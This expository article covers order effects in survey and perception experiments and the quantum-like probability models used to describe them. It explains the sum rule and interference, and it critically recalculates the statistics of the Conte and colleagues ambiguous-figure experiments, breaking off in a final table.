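# Order effects and violations of classical probability in human judgement: quantum-like models and the evidence for them

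## What the sum rule says and how it is tested on people

An order effect occurs when people answer two questions differently depending on which is asked first. Survey researchers know such effects well. Since the 1990s some physicists and psychologists have argued from these effects, and from similar experiments on perception, that human answers violate a basic rule of classical probability, the law of total probability or "sum rule". They describe the answers with quantum-like models, which use the probability mathematics of quantum theory, but they do not claim that the brain is a quantum system. Critics reply that the experiments do not violate the sum rule, because they compare two quantities that need not be equal.

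### Probability and the sum rule

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely an event is. In 1933 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published the axioms that most people still use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives a simple version, in which no probability is negative, the full set of possibilities has probability 1, and if two events cannot happen together, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. This last axiom is called additivity, and most of what follows relies on it. For example, a fair die shows an even number with probability 3/6, because 2, 4 and 6 exclude one another and each has probability 1/6. "Classical probability" means the theory that follows from these axioms, as opposed to quantum probability.

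The axioms don't specify whether a probability measures how confident a person is or how often something happens. The second reading is easier to use for experiments on many people. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Probability theory*, an event has a probability under a fixed set of conditions, and that probability is roughly the fraction of trials in which the event occurs when those conditions are repeated many times. So if A is a yes to some question, p(A) is the share of people who would say yes under particular circumstances of asking, and those circumstances are part of its definition.

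Conditional probability narrows the base. The probability of A given B, written p(A|B), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B:

p(A|B) = p(A and B) / p(B)

Suppose that 100 people answer a question B and then a question A, and that their answers (invented here) fall out like this:

| | Yes to A | No to A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to B | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| No to B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
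| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Sixty of the 100 people say yes to B, so p(B) is 0.60. Of those 60, 45 also say yes to A, so p(A|B) is 45/60, or 0.75. Of the 40 who say no to B, 10 say yes to A, so p(A|not B) is 0.25. p(B|A) differs from p(A|B) because it is a share of the 55 people who say yes to A, which makes it 45/55, or about 0.82.

How many people say yes to A overall? One can read off the bottom of the column, or one can go through the rows:

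p(A) = p(B) p(A|B) + p(not B) p(A|not B) = 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55

This is the sum rule, and it follows from additivity and the definition of conditional probability. Multiplying p(A|B) by p(B) undoes the division in the definition and gives p(A and B), which is 45 people in 100. Multiplying p(A|not B) by p(not B) gives p(A and not B), which is 10 in 100. Nobody says both yes and no to B, so the two shares add up to p(A). The rule also makes p(A) a weighted average of the two conditional rates, so in this table it has to lie between 0.25 and 0.75.

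Everybody must fall under either B or not B, and nobody under both. *Total Probability* (Zhe, 2025) gives the general form for any number of events, with one term for each, provided that the events are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. If eight people had answered "don't know" to B, the sum would need a third term for them.

The sum rule always holds within a single table, because everyone who said yes to A is counted in one of its two rows. Showing a violation therefore requires an estimate of p(A) from outside that table.

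Classical probability is also the usual standard for coherent belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 0.75 confident that a claim is true and 0.30 confident that it is false. She should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. If people's judgements regularly break the sum rule, either people are irrational by this standard or it is the wrong standard for them. But the standard applies to one person's beliefs at one time, so a mismatch between two groups of different people does not by itself show that anyone is irrational.

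### Ambiguous figures

Some of the best-known evidence comes from perception, where the "question" is what a person sees. These experiments usually use an ambiguous figure, an unchanging picture that a viewer can see in two ways, but only one at a time. The Necker cube, which the Swiss crystallographer Louis Albert Necker published in 1832, is a line drawing of a cube with all its edges showing. Nothing in the drawing indicates depth, so the viewer sees either the lower-left or the upper-right square as the front. Rubin's vase, from about 1915, shows a white vase between two black profiles that face each other, and the viewer sees either the vase or the faces.

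People see either the vase or the faces in Rubin's picture, not both at once, because the two share an edge. Filevich, Becker and colleagues (2017) explain in *Seeing Double* that, according to Gestalt psychology, the school that studied how vision groups parts into wholes, such an edge bounds a figure on one side and leaves the other side as background. Each region is then either figure or ground. The Necker cube works a little differently. Each part of the drawing is ambiguous on its own, but the visual system settles on one of the two sets of depths that make a consistent cube.

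A viewer's reading of an ambiguous picture flips every few seconds although the picture stays the same. Kornmeier and Bach (2012), in *Ambiguous figures*, review two explanations. The first is that the groups of nerve cells behind the two readings inhibit each other, and the active group tires until the other takes over. The second is that attention, expectation and learning drive the change. Some good evidence supports the second, since viewers who do not know that another reading exists seldom or never see a flip, and fatigue alone should cause flips whether or not they know. Kornmeier and Bach think that both kinds of process contribute. *Visual imagination can influence visual perception* reports that looking at an unambiguous cube first can also push a person towards seeing the Necker cube in the same orientation, or towards the opposite one.

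Sounds can be ambiguous too. In the standard example, a low and a high tone repeat in the pattern low-high-low-pause. Listeners hear either a single galloping rhythm or two separate streams of beeps. *Sensory processing sensitivity is associated with state-dependent stabilization of perceptual organization* describes how they switch spontaneously between the two while the tones stay the same.

To turn a perception into a yes/no answer, the experimenter labels one reading "yes" (or +) and the other "no" (or −), and asks the viewer to press a key on becoming aware of one of them. A report of which way a cube points then has the same form as a reply to an opinion poll. This coding loses information, because viewers may see both readings at once. In an online survey of 282 people by Filevich and colleagues, roughly 40% of replies were that the respondent saw both readings at once or found that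 easier. The respondents were mostly psychology students and the questionnaire offered "simultaneously" as a ready-made answer, so the exact figure deserves little trust. But 17 people who had often chosen that answer then viewed other ambiguous pictures in a brain scanner, and their reports of seeing both lasted 12.3 seconds on average, against 9.4 and 8.7 for the two single readings, a difference that was not statistically significant. Offering only two keys guarantees that B and not B cover every key press, but it is less certain that they cover everything people saw.

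### The two-group design

Researchers who test the sum rule on people usually estimate p(A) from a separate group. In *Mental States Follow Quantum Mechanics During Perception and Cognition of Ambiguous Figures*, Conte, Khrennikov and colleagues (2009) used two figures, A and B, each with two readings, and divided their participants at random into two equal groups. One group saw only figure A and pressed a key when they became aware of one reading. The other group did the same with figure B, then saw figure A about 800 milliseconds after responding and reported on that too. The experimenters worded the question as neutrally as they could and kept the figures' apparent size the same for every viewer, since apparent size affects how people perceive such figures.

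The first group supplies p(A), the left-hand side of the sum rule. The second group supplies the right-hand side, which combines the share of people who say yes to B with the shares who say yes to A among those who said yes to B and among those who said no. Suppose the table above records the second group, and 70 of the 100 people in the first group say yes to A when asked it alone. The left-hand side is then 0.70 and the right-hand side 0.55, so the sum rule appears to fail by 0.15.

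When computed from the second group's own answers, the right-hand side equals the share of that group who said yes to A, whatever they said about B. So the test is whether people say yes to A as often after answering B as they do without being asked B.

Reading the gap as a violation of the sum rule therefore takes a premise, namely that A has the same probability in both groups. Write p₁ for probabilities in the group that gets only A, and p₂ for those in the group that gets B first. The sum rule itself says

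p₂(A) = p₂(B) p₂(A|B) + p₂(not B) p₂(A|not B)

and this holds automatically. The equation that the data contradict has p₁(A) on the left, and to put it there one must assume that p₁(A) = p₂(A). Random assignment supports part of this assumption, because it makes the two groups alike, apart from chance, at the moment the experiment begins. It does nothing about what happens afterwards, when one group meets figure B and the other does not. Dzhafarov and Kon (2017), in *On Universality of Classical Probability with Contextually Labeled Random Variables*, reject the premise, and most of the disagreement about what the gap means turns on whether they are right.

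### Order effects

In a study of question order, two groups answer the same two questions in opposite orders. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a town survey asks "Is the bus service here good?" and "Is this a good town to live in?" When the town question comes first, 62% of people say yes to it, and when it comes second, 50% do. For the bus question, the figures are 40% when it comes first and 46% when it comes second. These differences are order effects. The complete record for each order consists of four shares: yes to both questions, no to both, and the two mixed combinations. An order effect can appear in any of these shares even when the separate yes rates for each question barely change.

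Dzhafarov and Kon give an example of an order effect that could hardly be larger, yet needs no psychology to explain. One question is "Is this the first question I am asking?" and the other is "Is this the second question I am asking?" An attentive person answers yes to both when they are asked in that order, and no to both when the order is reversed.

Any study of question order contains the two-group comparison twice, once for each question. People who get the town question first do not yet know that a question about buses is coming, so their answers can stand in for those of a group that gets only the town question. In this example, the gap between their answers and those of people who get the town question second is 12 percentage points.

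### Telling a gap from chance

Two random groups will almost never produce identical percentages, even if there is no real difference between them. A significance test on two proportions estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Conte and colleagues used the chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with the counts expected if both groups had the same probability.

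In the invented example, one group gave 70 yes answers out of 100 and the other gave 55. Together they gave 125 out of 200, so if the groups did not differ, we would expect 62.5 yes and 37.5 no answers in each. Each of the four counts is off by 7.5. Squaring that difference, dividing it by each expected count and adding the results gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.8. A table of this size has one degree of freedom, because once the totals are fixed a single cell determines the rest. For such a table, chance alone gives a value above 3.84 in 5% of cases, and researchers conventionally call any value above that significant. Chance alone gives a value of 4.8 or more about 3 times in 100, so the p-value is 0.03. The p-value is neither the probability p(A) nor the probability that the two groups are really the same.

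If the percentages stay the same but each group has only 20 people, with 14 yes answers against 11, the same calculation gives a chi-square of 0.96, which chance would reach or exceed about one time in three. In a survey by Filevich and colleagues, 39% of men and 41% of women reported seeing both readings at once, and the test gave a chi-square of 0.094 and a p-value of 0.759. If men and women did not differ, a gap at least that large would appear about three times in four, so this gap is too small to count as evidence of a difference.

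The perception experiments have tended to be small, so a difference between groups must be large to reach statistical significance. Conte and colleagues ran four, with 52 to 72 people in each, or 26 to 36 per group. When about half of the people say yes, the gap between two groups of 36 must be roughly 23 percentage points to reach the 5% level in a standard test, and the gap between two groups of 26 must be about 27.

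## How a quantum-like model produces interference and order effects

People may say yes to question A more or less often after answering question B than when asked A alone. Quantum-like models account for this difference by representing a state of mind as an arrow and an answer as a direction, and assuming that giving an answer turns the arrow.

### States, answers and probabilities

A quantum-like model represents a person's state of mind about some questions as a vector (an arrow) of length one. Each yes/no question has two axes at right angles, one for yes and one for no. The arrow's projection onto the yes axis is the distance along that axis to the point where a perpendicular from the arrow's tip lands. The square of this distance is the probability of a yes. Because the arrow has length one, its projection equals the cosine of the angle between the arrow and the axis. An arrow at 45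 degrees to both axes has projections of about 0.71, so yes and no each have probability 0.5. By Pythagoras's theorem, the two probabilities always add up to 1. Physicists call this way of getting probabilities Born's rule, after Max Born.

Pothos and Busemeyer (2013), in *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?*, explain the rule with the question of whether a person is happy. If her arrow lies on the "happy" axis, she will certainly say yes. The "unhappy" axis has to be at right angles to it, because only then is her chance of saying no zero. Usually her arrow lies between the axes, in what physicists call a superposition. A classical model would treat her as already happy or unhappy, with the observer not knowing which. In the quantum-like model she is neither until she answers. Wang and Busemeyer (2015), in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity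 into Psychology*, connect this idea to a view that many psychologists hold for other reasons, that people construct attitudes when asked for them rather than looking them up in memory.

Once she has answered, her arrow moves onto the axis for that answer and has length one again. This is the projection postulate, or "collapse". If the interviewer immediately repeats the question, she gives the same answer with probability 1.

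In a space with more than two dimensions, an answer can take up a plane or something larger instead of a single axis. Any of these is called a subspace. As before, we project the arrow onto the subspace, square the length of the projection, and stretch the projection back to length one after the answer. Models that follow these rules are called projective. The first quantum-like models of judgement were projective, but Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025) argue in *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* that projective models can't cover all the known effects and that a broader class, quantum instruments, has to replace them.

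Two questions are incompatible if the model gives them different pairs of axes, set at an angle to each other. After someone says yes to B, her arrow lies on B's yes axis, which is at an angle to both of A's axes, so she must be uncertain about A. If the model instead treats the questions as compatible, it needs four axes, one for each combination of answers (yes to both, no to both and the two mixed cases). The order of asking then makes no difference and the probabilities are classical.

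The theory doesn't determine which questions are incompatible; Pothos and Busemeyer leave the modeller to decide that in advance. Wang and Busemeyer suggest that people form a compatible representation only for pairs of questions they have often considered together, because it has more dimensions and so takes more mental effort. They cite field experiments from the US presidential elections of 1988 and 1992, in which order effects on opinions about political issues shrank as the election approached. This fits their suggestion, but order effects would also shrink if voters had made up their minds by then.

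### Two slits and the interference term

The idea of interference comes from physics. *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* introduce it with a machine gun that sprays bullets at a wall with two holes. Each bullet that gets through used one hole or the other, so the chance that a bullet lands at a given spot behind the wall is the sum of the chances for the two holes. For electrons, the chances don't add up this way. The University of Maryland's *Two Slit Interference Pattern* describes counting the electrons that arrive along a screen with one slit blocked, then with the other blocked. The curve with both slits open isn't the sum of those two curves, and at some spots fewer electrons arrive with both slits open than with one.

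Water waves also produce this pattern, because a crest that meets a trough cancels it. Quantum theory reproduces the pattern by giving each route a number called an amplitude, which can be negative. It adds the amplitudes for the two routes and then squares the total. If a detector records which slit each electron used, the pattern vanishes, and the theory instead squares the amplitudes before adding them.

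In a quantum-like model, the slit corresponds to the answer to B, and landing at a given spot corresponds to answering yes to A. Let x be the amplitude for reaching "yes to A" by way of "yes to B". It is the projection of the person's arrow onto B's yes axis, multiplied by the projection of that axis onto A's yes axis. Let y be the amplitude for reaching "yes to A" by way of "no to B". An arrow in a plane is the sum of its components along any two perpendicular axes, just as a walk north-east is a walk east plus a walk north, so the arrow's projection onto A's yes axis is x + y. As before, p₁ stands for people asked only A, and p₂ for those asked B first.

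p₁(A) = (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy

p₂(A) = x² + y²

Here x² is p₂(B) p₂(A|B) and y² is p₂(not B) p₂(A|not B), the two summands of the sum rule. The interference term is 2xy. To compare its size across experiments, researchers divide it by twice the square root of the product of the summands, which gives the interference coefficient λ.

### An example in the plane

For example, a person's arrow might be at 0 degrees, the "yes to B" axis at 30 degrees and the "yes to A" axis at 60 degrees. The "no" axes are at right angles to these, at 120 degrees for B and 150 degrees for A.

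If A is asked alone, the angle between the arrow and the yes axis is 60 degrees. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so the chance of a yes is 0.5 squared, or 0.25.

If B comes first, the person says yes to B with probability 0.75, the square of the cosine of 30 degrees. Her arrow then moves to 30 degrees, another 30 degrees from "yes to A", so she says yes to A with probability 0.75. Otherwise, with probability 0.25, she says no to B. Her arrow moves to 120 degrees, which is 60 degrees from "yes to A", and she says yes to A with probability 0.25. In total,

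p₂(A) = 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625

The interference term is 0.25 − 0.625 = −0.375, and λ is −0.375 / (2 × √(0.5625 × 0.0625)) = −1. The amplitudes for the routes through "yes to B" and "no to B" are 0.75 and −0.25. They sum to 0.5, whose square is again 0.25.

So this person goes from a 25% chance of saying yes to A to a 62.5% chance, only because someone asked her about B first. Answering B put her arrow on one of two axes, and on average those axes are closer to "yes to A" than she was at the start. With both orders of asking, the model gives these probabilities:

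| | B first, then A | A first, then B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| Yes to B, no to A | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| No to B, yes to A | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| No to both | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |
| All who say yes to A | 0.6250 | 0.2500 |
| All who say yes to B | 0.7500 | 0.3750 |

The chance of a yes to both questions is three times as large when B comes first. This order effect has the same origin as the interference term. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) calls interference the stronger of the two, because interference always implies an order effect. If all four shares were the same in both orders, the total for "yes to A" would be the same too. When A comes first, that total is the rate for A alone, so there would be no interference. An order effect can occur without interference, because the four shares can change while the total for A stays the same.

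If the angle between the two pairs of axes were 5 degrees instead of 30, the order effects would be much smaller. Pothos and Busemeyer compare this angle to a correlation, because when the axes for two answers are close together, accepting one answer makes the other likely.

### Why the plane gives only 1 or −1

When the amplitudes are ordinary numbers and neither is zero, λ has to be 1 or −1, whatever the angles, which is why the example gave exactly −1. The interference term is 2xy, and the divisor is 2√(x²y²), which is 2xy without its sign. Values of λ calculated from real data fall between the two.

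One remedy is to use complex numbers. A complex number has a size and an angle, and physicists call the angle its phase. Positive numbers have phase 0 and negative numbers have phase 180 degrees. If the phases of x and y differ by θ, the squared size of their sum is

x² + y² + 2 × (size of x) × (size of y) × cos θ

where x² and y² now stand for squared sizes. It follows that λ = cos θ, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Keep the four probabilities of the "B first" case above and vary only the phase. The chance of a yes to A alone then goes from 0.25 at 180 degrees to 0.4375 at 120, 0.625 at 90 and 1 at 0. Classically it could only lie between the two conditional rates, 0.25 and 0.75.

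λ can also fall between −1 and 1 in a space with more dimensions, provided that "yes to A" is at least a plane. Take three perpendicular axes, and let "yes to B" be the first axis and "no to B" the plane of the other two. The person's arrow points halfway between the first axis and the second. Let "no to A" be the diagonal that makes equal angles with all three axes, and "yes to A" the plane perpendicular to it. Asked A alone, the person says yes with probability 1/3. After either answer to B, the probability of a yes to A is 2/3. Each summand is 1/3, the interference term is −1/3, and λ is −1/2. The routes through "yes to B" and "no to B" end in arrows that point in different directions within the "yes to A" plane, and λ is the cosine of the angle between them. If "yes to A" were a single axis, both arrows would lie on the same line and λ would be 1 or −1.

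In this example, the probability of A alone is lower than the probability of A after either a yes or a no to B. A weighted average of those two probabilities could not be lower than both. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) identifies this as the useful feature of the interference term for experiments on choice, where people sometimes choose an option less often when they don't know whether something happened than when they know that it did or know that it didn't.

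A value of λ between −1 and 1 in group data doesn't prove that the model needs complex numbers. People's arrows may start in different places, and if λ is 1 for some people and −1 for others, the pooled value falls in between.

Moreira and Wichert (2017), in *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?*, question the label "quantum" because most models fitted to order effects use no complex numbers, and they reproduce the same probabilities by projecting ordinary vectors, without quantum theory. They would use the simpler version just to predict order effects, and the quantum version to explain them within a more general theory. Under either label, projecting a vector onto one axis and then another differs from reading proportions off a single table of probabilities.

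### Starting from the data

The models above start with a state and some axes and calculate the answers from them. Jerome Busemeyer, Emmanuel Pothos, Peter Bruza and Zheng Wang build their models this way, guided by psychological considerations in where they put the axes. In one of Pothos and Busemeyer's examples, the axes for "employed" and "happy" lie close together because having a job tends to go with being happy.

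Andrei Khrennikov, a mathematician at Växjö in Sweden, works in the opposite direction, starting from the idea that every probability belongs to a context, the full set of conditions under which someone collects the answers. According to *'Quantum probabilities' as context depending probabilities*, the three curves in the two-slit experiment with electrons come from three different contexts, one with both slits open and two with only one open. No rule of ordinary probability theory requires the first curve to equal the sum of the other two.

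Khrennikov, in *Brain as quantum-like computer*, then goes from observed frequencies to a quantum state. He needs the rate of yes to A alone, the rate of yes to B, and the rates of yes to A after each answer to B. In the invented figures from the explanation of the sum rule, the rate for A alone was 0.70 and the summands were 0.45 and 0.10. The interference term is therefore 0.15, and

λ = 0.15 / (2 × √(0.45 × 0.10)) ≈ 0.35

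Because this lies between −1 and 1, Khrennikov writes it as the cosine of an angle, here about 69 degrees, and calls the case trigonometric. He then writes the amplitude for "yes to A" as √0.45 plus √0.10, with the second term rotated by a phase of 69 degrees. The squared magnitude of the sum is 0.70, as it should be. He constructs the amplitude for "no to A" in the same way and calls the pair a "mental wave function".

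Nyman (2009), in *On consistency of the quantum-like representation algorithm*, lists the conditions this construction requires. All the probabilities must be above zero, λ must be between −1 and 1 inclusive, and the rates of yes to A after yes to B and after no to B must add up to 1. The invented figures meet the last condition, since 0.75 and 0.25 add up to 1. One could also build a second wave function from data in which A comes first. Nyman proves that the two wave functions describe the same state only if p(A|B) in one order equals p(B|A) in the other.

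If λ is greater than 1 or less than −1, no angle has it as its cosine. Khrennikov then uses the hyperbolic cosine, a related function with no upper limit, and replaces complex numbers with a different number system. With the invented figures, this would happen if fewer than about 13% or more than about 97% of those who got only A said yes. Physicists have never observed such "hyperbolic" interference. *Quantum-like representation algorithm for trichotomous observables* (2010) explains that λ always stays between −1 and 1 in quantum physics, but that researchers have to check this for data from other fields. When Khrennikov wrote *Brain as quantum-like computer*, there was no example of hyperbolic interference in human answers either. *Quantum-like Description of Probabilistic Data from Shafir-Tversky Experiments* (2007) reports one, from well-known experiments on choice.

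### What the models claim about minds and brains

Neither approach requires quantum physics in the brain. Pothos and Busemeyer use quantum probability only as a mathematical framework, and they are "agnostic" on the controversial issue of applying quantum physics to brain physiology. Khrennikov writes that his approach has nothing to do with the theories of Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, who look for quantum processes inside brain cells, and he prefers the term "quantum-like" for this reason. He doesn't claim that those theories must be false. In his *Quantum-like Probabilistic Models outside Physics*, the wave function is a consistent way to work with incomplete information, and the system it describes can be a person, an economy or a society.

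The two approaches differ in what the state describes. Pothos and Busemeyer often use it to describe one person's state of mind. Khrennikov's wave function describes a context, such as a group of students with the same training, and no individual needs to be in a superposition. It also leaves out much about the context, since two different contexts get the same wave function if they produce the same rates for the two chosen questions.

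Khrennikov speculates about the brain, but he treats neurons as classical. He suggests that the brain might track how often groups of neurons fire in two separate regions and combine the frequencies into a wave function, so that it need not track every joint firing pattern. Interference in people's answers is not direct evidence for this hypothesis.

The connection between psychology and quantum theory is older than these models. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James described how consciousness in some people can split into parts that ignore each other, which he called "complementary". The physicist Niels Bohr introduced complementarity into quantum theory in 1927, for measurements that exclude one another but are all necessary for a full description. Pothos and Busemeyer write that Bohr borrowed the idea of incompatibility from James. Wang and Busemeyer say more cautiously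 that historians still debate this, though many think James influenced Bohr at least indirectly. Bohr thought complementarity applied to psychology but never made a formal model of it.

### What λ cannot test, and what can fail

Before their experiments with ambiguous figures, Conte and colleagues wrote that a nonzero λ would make it "certain" that mental states behave in a quantum-like way. This doesn't follow, because λ is just the difference between how often people give a particular answer to A alone and how often they give it after B, divided by a positive number. It is nonzero whenever the two groups give that answer at different rates, for any reason. A disturbance in one group's room, such as a fire alarm, would probably make λ nonzero too.

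Nor does it help that the quantum formula fits the data exactly. The formula is

p₁(A) = p₂(B) p₂(A|B) + p₂(not B) p₂(A|not B) + 2λ√(p₂(B) p₂(A|B) p₂(not B) p₂(A|not B))

Khrennikov proves the formula by substituting the definition of λ. The square root and the summands then cancel, leaving p₁(A) = p₁(A). Since λ is calculated from the rate for A alone and the two summands, it can't predict any of them. If the hyperbolic case is also allowed, every possible value of λ has a representation, so the last restriction disappears.

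*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* warns against confusing interference in answer data with superposition in quantum theory, because classical models can show interference too. *Quantum-Like Spatial Decision Dynamics* (2026), which studies how people choose routes in virtual environments, treats a nonzero interference value as only descriptive. It counts the result as support for a quantum-like model only if a phase estimated in some environments predicts the interference in new ones better than classical models of context and memory do.

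*Contextual Measurement Model and Quantum Theory* (2023) states that zero interference (λ = 0) is necessary but not sufficient for a classical description. In the example in the plane, when the phase is 90 degrees, A gets a yes with probability 0.625 whether or not B comes first, so λ is zero. But the probability of a yes to both questions still depends on the order. It is 0.5625 when B comes first and about 0.47 when A does.

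A model is testable only if it predicts more numbers than it has adjustable quantities. Two groups that answer A and B in opposite orders supply six independent numbers, because the four shares in each order must add up to 1. The complex version of the plane model has three adjustable quantities: the angle between the two pairs of axes, the starting chance of a yes to B, and the phase. That leaves three equations that the data could violate, all of which follow from a law called reciprocity.

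Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derive it as follows. Suppose that each answer is a single axis. After a yes to B, the arrow lies on B's yes axis, wherever it was before. The chance of a yes to A is then the squared cosine of the angle between B's yes axis and A's yes axis. After a yes to A, the arrow lies on A's yes axis, and the chance of a yes to B is the squared cosine of the same angle. So

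p(A|B) = p(B|A)

where the left side comes from people who get B first and the right side from people who get A first. The same argument applies to the other three pairs of answers. In the example in the plane both sides are 0.75.

A rule for a single order of asking follows from this. Someone who has said yes to A must say either yes or no to B, so p(B|A) + p(not B|A) = 1. Reciprocity allows us to swap each term:

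p(A|B) + p(A|not B) = 1

This is Nyman's condition for the table. In a two-group experiment, the same answers are used to calculate λ and to test this condition, but only the condition can fail. If 80% of people say yes to A after saying yes to B, the condition holds only if 20% say yes to A after saying no to B.

Classical probability does not require p(A|B) and p(B|A) to be equal. If question order made no difference, they would be equal only when the same proportion of people said yes to A as to B, or when nobody said yes to both. For this equality to hold for all four combinations of yes and no answers, both questions would have to split people exactly in half, unless the answers always agreed or always disagreed.

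Reciprocity is demanding because a person's state after saying yes to B doesn't depend on their state before. An enthusiast and someone who hesitated before saying yes end up in the same state, so they have the same chance of then saying yes to A. Khrennikov acknowledges how strong this is with the example of a poll about pollution and petrol prices. Among people who give a particular answer about prices, the share who oppose pollution would have to be the same in the United States, Britain and France.

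Modellers can avoid the reciprocity rule by giving answers more dimensions. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues describe a case in which "yes to A" is an axis and "yes to B" is a plane at 45 degrees to it. After a yes to A, the chance of a yes to B is 0.5. After a yes to B, the arrow can be anywhere in the plane, even at right angles to A's axis, where the chance of a yes to A is zero. The example with three axes also breaks the rule, since the rates of yes to A after the two answers to B are both 2/3 and add up to 4/3 instead of 1. This freedom matters because most of the survey data that Boyer-Kassem and colleagues checked violate reciprocity.

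Projective models of any dimension must still satisfy the QQ equality, meaning that people give different answers to the two questions equally often in both orders. In the table above, the two mixed rows add up to 0.25 whichever question comes first. In the example with three axes they add up to 1/2 in both orders, even though reciprocity fails there. Wang and Busemeyer regard the equality as their strongest test, since it has no parameters to adjust. Quantum instruments are free of this constraint too. Fuyama and colleagues point out that the kind they recommend for human judgement can either satisfy the equality or violate it.

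## The experiments with ambiguous figures and sounds

λ is nonzero whenever two groups answer A at different rates, so the perception experiments count as evidence only if the gaps between their groups are larger than chance would produce. Elio Conte of the University of Bari in Italy ran the main experiments with Andrei Khrennikov and others, and published them between 2003 and 2009. They concluded that mental states follow quantum mechanics. But when the statistics are recalculated with the number of participants, none of the gaps is statistically significant, and neither is the gap in a similar experiment with music.

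### The first experiments in Bari

*A Preliminar Evidence of Quantum Like Behavior in Measurements of Mental States* (Conte, Todarello and colleagues, 2003) describes three experiments with 98 medical students. Some students saw only figure A. The others saw figure B and then, about two seconds later, figure A. Each figure stayed on a large screen for three seconds while the students marked on a form whether they judged "figures to be equal or not". So they were comparing figures, rather than reporting which of two readings of a figure they saw.

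In *Some Remarks on an Experiment Suggesting Quantum Like Behavior of Cognitive Entities*, Conte, Todarello and colleagues (2007) explain why they expected quantum-like behaviour here. They think judging an ambiguous figure is like a man being shown a photograph of a woman he has never seen and asked whether he likes her. He has no answer until he forms one, and the circumstances can affect it. If he were asked whether he has read Dante, he would already have an answer, and his reply would only report it.

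*A Conclusive Experimentation Evidences that Mental States Follow Quantum Mechanics* (Conte, Khrennikov and colleagues, 2008) reports a fourth experiment. Its 26 participants saw two animal pictures, one that looks like either a cat or a swan and one that looks like either a stork or a rabbit. The counts for this experiment come from a list of every participant's answers. The counts for the first three were worked out from the published proportions, which fit only certain whole numbers of people.

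| Participants | Yes to A alone | Yes to A after B |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 18 of 26 (69%) | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| 24 | 8 of 14 (57%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| 21 | 5 of 11 (45%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| 26 (cat counts as yes) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |

In the first three experiments together, 31 of 51 students said yes to A alone and 31 of 47 said yes to A after B. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 60% of the time. Conte and colleagues instead averaged the three experiments' rates for each condition and compared the two averages with Student's t-test. They got a p-value of 0.33 and still took the difference as evidence of quantum-like behaviour, though they asked for more experiments.

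The second experiment also shows that λ can be undefined. All ten students who saw B said yes to it, so one of the two summands is zero, and calculating λ would require dividing by zero. Conte and colleagues avoided this by averaging the proportions from the three experiments, and reported λ = −0.23. But they took the classical sum in the numerator from a separate average. Using the same averaged proportions throughout the formula gives λ = −0.05.

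Conte and colleagues wrote that the fourth experiment "unequivocally confirms" their conclusion, but an exact test on its 26 people gives a p-value of 0.41. Their own t-test over all four experiments gave 0.095, also above the usual threshold of 0.05.

They also suggested that the phase angle, whose cosine is λ, might be the same for all normal people, at about 97 to 99 degrees. But an angle near 90 degrees means that λ is near zero, so a few small gaps would give similar angles whatever caused them. In the 2009 experiments, the angles for the same kind of answer ranged from 55 to 104 degrees.

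### Four experiments with 256 viewers

The 2009 experiments were larger. Conte and colleagues tested 256 people aged 19 to 22, each sitting 60 cm from a monitor. After each answer, the researchers checked that the viewer had noticed the figure's ambiguity before choosing.

The first experiment used geometrical figures, and the second used ambiguous pictures of animals. The third used the same animal pictures with A and B swapped. The fourth used animal pictures with a conflict of meaning, based on the Stroop effect. In the best-known example of this effect, people are slow to name the ink colour of a word if the word is the name of a different colour.

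In the table, "yes" stands for the reading that the experimenters labelled +. The rate after B is the classical sum.

| Experiment | People | Yes to A alone | Yes to A after B | Gap | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Geometrical figures | 72 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.354 |
| 2. Animals | 52 | 0.615 | 0.769 | −0.154 | −0.204 |
| 3. Animals, roles exchanged | 64 | 0.500 | 0.625 | −0.125 | −0.250 |
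| 4. Animals with conflict | 68 | 0.647 | 0.471 | 0.176 | 0.567 |

Seeing B first lowered the share of people who said yes to A in experiments 1 and 4 and raised it in experiments 2 and 3. A quantum-like model can accommodate either direction, but nobody predicted the directions in advance. Random variation would also produce differences in both directions, which would tend to cancel when the experiments are combined. Over the four experiments, 61% of people said yes to A alone and 58% said yes to A after seeing B.

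The values of λ make the gaps look more different than they are. Experiments 1 and 4 have nearly the same gap, but λ is 0.35 in experiment 1 and 0.57 in experiment 4, where the divisor is small because very few people said yes to both figures. λ also depends on whether one counts the yes or the no answers. In experiment 2, it is −0.20 for yes and 0.71 for no, although the two gaps differ only in sign.

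### Recalculating the significance

Conte and colleagues published chi-square values of 5.71, 5.55, 3.44 and 6.58 for the four gaps. Three of these are above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Conte and colleagues state that the significance exceeds 95%, but their table gives a p-value of 0.064 for the third experiment.

The published values are too high, because the calculation appears to have used percentages in place of numbers of people. One can check this from the published proportions. With equal groups of 36, 26, 32 and 34 people, the proportions correspond to whole numbers:

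| | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People per group | 36 | 26 | 32 | 34 |
| Yes to A alone | 24 | 16 | 16 | 22 |
| Yes to B | 20 | 16 | 20 | 12 |
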